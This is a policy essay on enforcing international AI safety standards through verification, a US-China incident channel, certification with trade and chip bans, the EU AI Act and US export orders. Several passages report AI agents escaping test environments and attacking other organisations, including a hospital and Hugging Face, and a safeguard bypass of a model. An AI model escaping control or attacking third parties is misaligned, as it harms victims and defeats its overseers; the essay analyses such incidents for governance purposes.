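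Suppose each of the six sources independently had a 30% chance of revealing a violation. Together they would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6). The three that depend on people could start soonest, and alone would have a 66% chance. The true figures could be much lower. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these three unclear, and a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

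Ansari is more pessimistic because the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Tracking chips is practical while only a few companies make them, but more companies may be making them by the time chips with built-in records are common. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models come to need less computing power, the search for unknown sites will be the first method to fail. Governments may also refuse verification for political reasons. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that verification without proper limits could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power.

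The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Harack and colleagues accept that nobody can verify rules on data centres today, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known sites to remain workable. They disagree mainly about how much certainty a government should demand. Ansari suggests following nuclear inspectors, who aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible. That is probably good enough for a safety standard that delays each company by 60 days, because a country that discovers cheating after a month has lost little and can stop complying. A permanent ban on the most powerful systems would need much stronger proof, since a single undetected violation could decide the outcome.

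### American and Chinese talks on AI incidents

The United States and China are starting with talks on AI safety, which are much easier than inspections. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a new round, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

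On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American chip export controls and that China didn't immediately say whether it accepted. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that some experts saw room for the countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

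Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days. The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the White House announced the same day that the two countries had established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026". On 28 September, The Express Tribune reported that China viewed the dialogue favourably (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

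Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The talks had still not taken place a week later, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

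The channel would not verify anything, because each country would decide what to report. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack unless someone called quickly to explain. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, for a similar reason.

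Alerts could also build up some evidence about whether each government is honest. China could compare an American warning with what its own power company recorded, and the United States could do the same with Chinese warnings. The two governments would first have to agree on which incidents require an alert and how soon, so that the comparison is fair. The hospital break-in described earlier would be a good test case, because nobody was hurt and a government might be tempted to keep quiet.

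## Using market access and penalties to enforce the standard

If a country is found breaking the standard, other governments can't police it directly, but they can stop buying its AI and selling it chips. Countries apply the same principle in aviation when they bar airlines whose home regulators they don't trust. Trager and colleagues propose a detailed plan for applying this principle to AI.

### How jurisdictional certification would work

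The plan has six steps, the last of them optional.

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards, and an International AI Organization publishes and updates them.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of applying them.
3. The organisation audits the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries.
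5. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. After a transition period, a country can keep its certificate only if its own law contains both bans.

In one version of the second step, the national regulator would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre that rented computing power to an unlicensed developer would face penalties and could lose its licence.

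The sixth step deals with a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement burdens the countries that do it, so each member would rather leave it to the others. If the bans are already in every member's law, they apply automatically unless a government changes the law. Trager and colleagues admit that this makes the agreement harder to launch. They also cite research finding that treaties tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, but governments may agree to trade penalties mainly when they already intend to keep the treaty.

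The organisation would certify countries rather than companies, mostly to keep developers' secrets from foreign inspectors. A national regulator can also act quickly under its own law, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to refer violations to the UN Security Council. As in aviation, a careful developer would lose its export markets if its government regulated badly, but this would give it a strong reason to lobby for better regulation.

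The scheme leaves out military and intelligence AI. That boundary could be hard to enforce, because a ministry might order a military version of a model that a company also sells to banks.

Trager and colleagues borrowed from three organisations. They modelled the third step on ICAO's audits of governments. The International Maritime Organization also audits governments, and other countries can detain or turn away ships from a badly regulated country. Even a well-run ship may face inspections and delays after visiting such a country's ports, which gives shipping companies a reason to avoid those ports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

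### When a country would join

The trade bans only work if the members buy enough. Suppose companies in Marland, an invented mid-sized country, earn $4 billion a year in profit by selling AI products abroad. If Marland stays out, it loses its sales to members. If it joins, it pays $1 billion a year for regulation and compliance, and it has to give up AI from uncertified countries. Giving up that AI would cost another $1 billion a year if no other country belonged, and less as more suppliers join.

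With s as the members' share of the world market, Marland's yearly gain from joining, in billions of dollars, is

4s − 1 − (1 − s) = 5s − 2

Marland breaks even when members make up 40% of the market. The last column of the table assumes that the main chip-making countries are also members and that losing access to their chips would cost an outsider $1.5 billion a year.

| Members' share of the market | Sales profit saved by joining | Cost of joining | Net gain | Net gain if members also withhold chips |
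|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.90 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| 40% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 | +1.50 |
| 60% | 2.40 | 1.40 | +1.00 | +2.50 |
| 80% | 3.20 | 1.20 | +2.00 | +3.50 |

The calculation leaves out safety, because Marland would get most of that benefit whether it joined or not.

Joining is like choosing between round and flat plugs, because the better choice depends on how many others have made it. A group with 15% of the market might stay at 15% for years, while one that started at 45% could attract Marland and then countries that are harder to persuade. Departures can also lead to more departures. If a country with 30% of the market left a group that had 60%, Marland's yearly gain of $1 billion would become a loss of $0.5 billion, and it would have reason to leave too. Chips make the group much easier to start, but this advantage lasts only while the countries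 that make them remain members.

### What happened to countries on the grey list

FATF comes closest to showing how a bad grade from an international body harms a country. FATF puts a country with serious gaps on its "grey list" if the country promises to fix them, and on its blacklist if the country won't cooperate. It asks other countries to take countermeasures against blacklisted ones, but the grey list doesn't restrict any transaction, so banks and investors decide for themselves whether to do less business with a grey-listed country.

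*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimates that gray-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, that is $1.9 billion less in a quarter. The estimate is based on quarterly data for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. A listed country may also lose investors for other reasons, such as slow growth or higher American interest rates, so Kida and Paetzold adjusted for these using lasso, a statistical technique that selects the influences that matter from a long list of candidates.

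Earlier studies, which Kida and Paetzold review, mostly found weaker effects. Kudrle found that listing had little systematic effect on 38 tax havens. Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world, but found no consistent change in the payments those countries sent.

A newer and much lower estimate, from Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), puts the fall in inflows at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. Their estimate is lower partly because they tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, and banks can often see a listing coming and may pull back before it happens. Their figure is probably the better guide to the effect of publishing a list, but the total cost of a bad assessment could well be higher.

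Even the smaller loss gives a government's critics at home a useful argument. La Trobe University (2024) found that businesses and civil society groups in some countries used the threat of economic harm to press governments to comply. Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of countries meeting FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. It is much harder to establish whether this has reduced money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their findings don't address that question. An AI list could similarly produce many new laws without making models safer.

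An AI list would also need a substitute for the banks. Nearly every country needs foreign banks to move its money, and those banks avoid listed countries without being ordered to, because they fear their own regulators. Cloud companies and chip makers are the nearest equivalent in AI. They could refuse customers from a listed country, but they would have little reason to unless their own governments penalised them for dealing with it.

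### The EU's powers over developers

The European Union already has most of the powers that a member of such a group would need, though it applies them to companies, not countries. The AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

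For a large developer, a regulator's power to block sales matters more than its power to fine. Larkfield, the invented company facing a 60-day delay, has $1 billion in revenue, so its largest fine would be about $30 million. Complying would cost it $70 million and gain it $25 million from customers, lower damages and cheaper insurance, leaving a net cost of $45 million. It would not comply just to avoid a $30 million fine, even if the fine were certain. If Europe provided a quarter of its revenue and it kept 40 cents of each dollar as profit, losing that market would cost it another $100 million. Larkfield would then comply if the chance of detection were above about 35%.

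The Commission's first big test concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

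The EU's legal case is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter thought the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. But Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers had been contesting the Act's reach since at least October. If the lawyers are right, the EU can ban a dangerous model from sale but can't do much about one that causes harm before its developer sells it.

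### An American order with worldwide effect

The United States went much further in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. It presumably had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. By 10:36 pm, AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) had reported that the company had announced both models were offline.

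Amazon had told officials that one of its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, and both models returned on 1 July.

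The department used a confidential letter that tells one company it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed this. Export rules cover the release of technology, such as handing over source code, but a customer who types a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on enough answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

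Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process "grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in getting its models back, but other developers would also find it hard to comply with a standard they couldn't read. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up an optional system for vetting new models. The Center for American Progress now calls the system "voluntary" in name only.

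| | EU AI Act | US export controls, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers within reach | Any that sell in the EU | Mainly American ones |
| Where customers lose the model | The EU | Worldwide |
| Speed | No formal investigation more than four months after the first disclosure | Models offline within hours |
| Requirements the developer can read | Yes, in the Act | None published |

A developer's home government can therefore enforce a standard far more completely than a foreign government can by restricting access to its market. The US government could impose a standard on American developers without a treaty, but not on Chinese ones, and using this power heavily may drive customers to Chinese developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on releasing and exporting models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. A European hospital that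 lost access to its AI model over a dispute it had no part in might reasonably look for another supplier.

### Chips as a reward for good regulation

The United States also nearly put in place the export half of jurisdictional certification. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes faced the strictest limits, and most of the world fell in between. The rule also covered exports of advanced models' weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and said it had "stifled American innovation".

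A country's group depended mostly on its relations with Washington, not on how well it regulated AI, so governments in the middle group had little reason to write safety laws. A certification scheme would give them a reason, but its members would need a common list of restricted chips and a rule, already used by export-control groups, that no member sells a customer what another member has refused. Otherwise a Korean company could take an order that an American one had turned down.

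### Tracing AI inside products

Customs officers can't see whether a product contains uncertified AI. A hospital knows who sold it a diagnostic program, but may not know that one of the seller's engineers used an uncertified model to write part of the code. If members identified only half of Marland's products, staying out would cost it half as much, and the market share at which joining pays would rise from 40% to 67%.

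Trager and colleagues point to the timber trade, where nobody can recognise responsibly harvested wood by sight either. Under the Forest Stewardship Council's rules, each company in the chain keeps records and passes certified wood only to other certified companies. This works partly because a tree has to pass through a sawmill, whereas text or code can come from anywhere, and a supplier can hide its origin by pasting it into a new file.

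Members could more easily enforce a narrower ban that covered only models and products that depend on a model while in use, such as a customer service program that sends each question to the developer's computers. Auditors can trace these through contracts, bills and network traffic. The ban would not cover products that were only designed with AI's help, such as a chair or a bridge. It would be somewhat weaker than a broader ban, but the developer would still lose most of the customers who pay it directly.

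### Weights that anyone can download

A ban on sales does little against a developer that gives its model away. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points. The most useful is before publication, when the developer's own government can require tests. American courts may limit even this requirement. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

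After a developer publishes a model's weights, members can still ban cloud companies from hosting the model and businesses from building products on it. Most banks and hospitals would obey, which would reduce accidents and deprive the developer of paid support contracts. But market access is a poor defence against misuse of published weights, because criminals would ignore the ban. The group would have to persuade or pressure the government of the country where the developer works, and that government would have little reason to listen if the developer earns little abroad.

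Chip controls may even encourage developers to publish their model weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that the 2025 rule restricted weights trained on American-controlled chips but exempted them once a developer published them. The paper expected countries in the middle group to turn to open models, many of them Chinese. To close that gap, a certification scheme would need to apply the same tests to a model whether its developer sold it or gave it away.

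### Retaliation

Aviation has a discouraging example of how excluded countries respond. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from its airports, including intercontinental flights. China forbade its airlines to take part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. In November the EU suspended the charge on intercontinental flights.

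Marland would face the same risk. If a non-member with 20% of the world market banned Marland's products as punishment for joining, Marland would lose another $0.8 billion a year, and joining would pay only if members held at least 56% of the market.

The EU's air safety list has fared better than its carbon charge and is now 20 years old. One likely reason is that the list relies on ICAO's standards, which the banned airlines' governments had accepted, while the carbon charge was Europe's idea. An AI ban will be easier to defend if the excluded countries helped write the standard, even if they later failed to meet it. Members could also promise to compensate each other for losses from retaliation, so that a large country couldn't pressure them one at a time.

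### What trade law allows

A country that loses sales could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably survive if they reduce the danger and aren't disguised protection for members' own companies. WTO rules allow restrictions that protect life and health. Judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive one would work. Preventing an epidemic is clearly important, but a complainant could argue that a ban contributes little if anyone can download the same model.

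The WTO's agreement on technical barriers presumes that a rule based on international standards is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, much as the EU presumes that a company following a listed standard obeys the law. But the agreement covers goods, and access to a model over the internet looks more like a service. Trager and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate how far trade law applies to AI.

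A WTO dispute over shrimp resembles the AI proposal. An American law barred shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the law's aim but faulted how the United States had applied it, because it had required other countries to adopt almost exactly its own programme and had given Caribbean countries more time than Asian ones. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that were equally effective, and in 2001 the judges upheld the ban. An AI scheme should likewise judge a country by how well its regulator controls the danger and give every country the same time to prepare.

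Governments can also invoke an exception for their essential security interests. The United States insists that WTO panels may not review such a claim, but a 2019 panel decided that it could, at least in part. The dispute matters less now because the WTO's appeal body has lacked enough judges to hear a case since December 2019, so a country that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop a government with a large market from banning uncertified AI, and it won't protect a small country from an unfair ban.

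### Harm to poorer countries

The grey list hurts poorer countries most. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after FATF removed them from the list. They also cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance, where they pass the required laws and bear the costs but little changes. An AI scheme could do similar damage if it cut a country off from chips and cheap models because the country couldn't afford a regulator.

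Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could inspect companies on a government's behalf, at that government's request. The country would save the cost of building a technical agency, though it would still have to punish offenders itself. Outside inspection may also be more convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to lift inspections, where a certificate signed by the building's owner wouldn't reassure many passengers.

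Certification could be much cheaper for the many countries that have no developer of advanced AI. They would need to control large data centres and the import and resale of chips, but would not need to test models. The organisation could certify these countries after a short review and concentrate its auditors on the few countries where developers train the most capable models.

### Countries that are too powerful to exclude

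International rules tend to bind the countries that write them less tightly than others. The IAEA's inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty check the declarations only of countries without nuclear weapons. Kida and Paetzold list 19 countries on FATF's grey list in February 2021, none of them in the G7. Rich countries may have better controls, but the G7 also founded FATF, which decides who is listed. Even the EU's AI Act, the strictest existing AI law, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including those used by the governments that wrote it.

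To keep the leading AI countries involved, Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats for them on the new organisation's board, as the IAEA does for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. This would probably help bring in the United States and China, but it would also make the board less likely to refuse either of them a certificate.

Excluding the United States would badly hurt other countries. A European ban on American AI would deprive European companies of the leading models, while American developers would keep their large home market. Taiwan and the Netherlands could put pressure on the United States, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. But both rely on the United States for their defence and would be reluctant to stop supplying it over a safety certificate.

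Other countries may not be able to check American models for themselves. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the Trump administration has not published its framework for vetting models, and that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a foreign regulator would have to either trust the US government's tests or ban models that its country's hospitals and banks already use.
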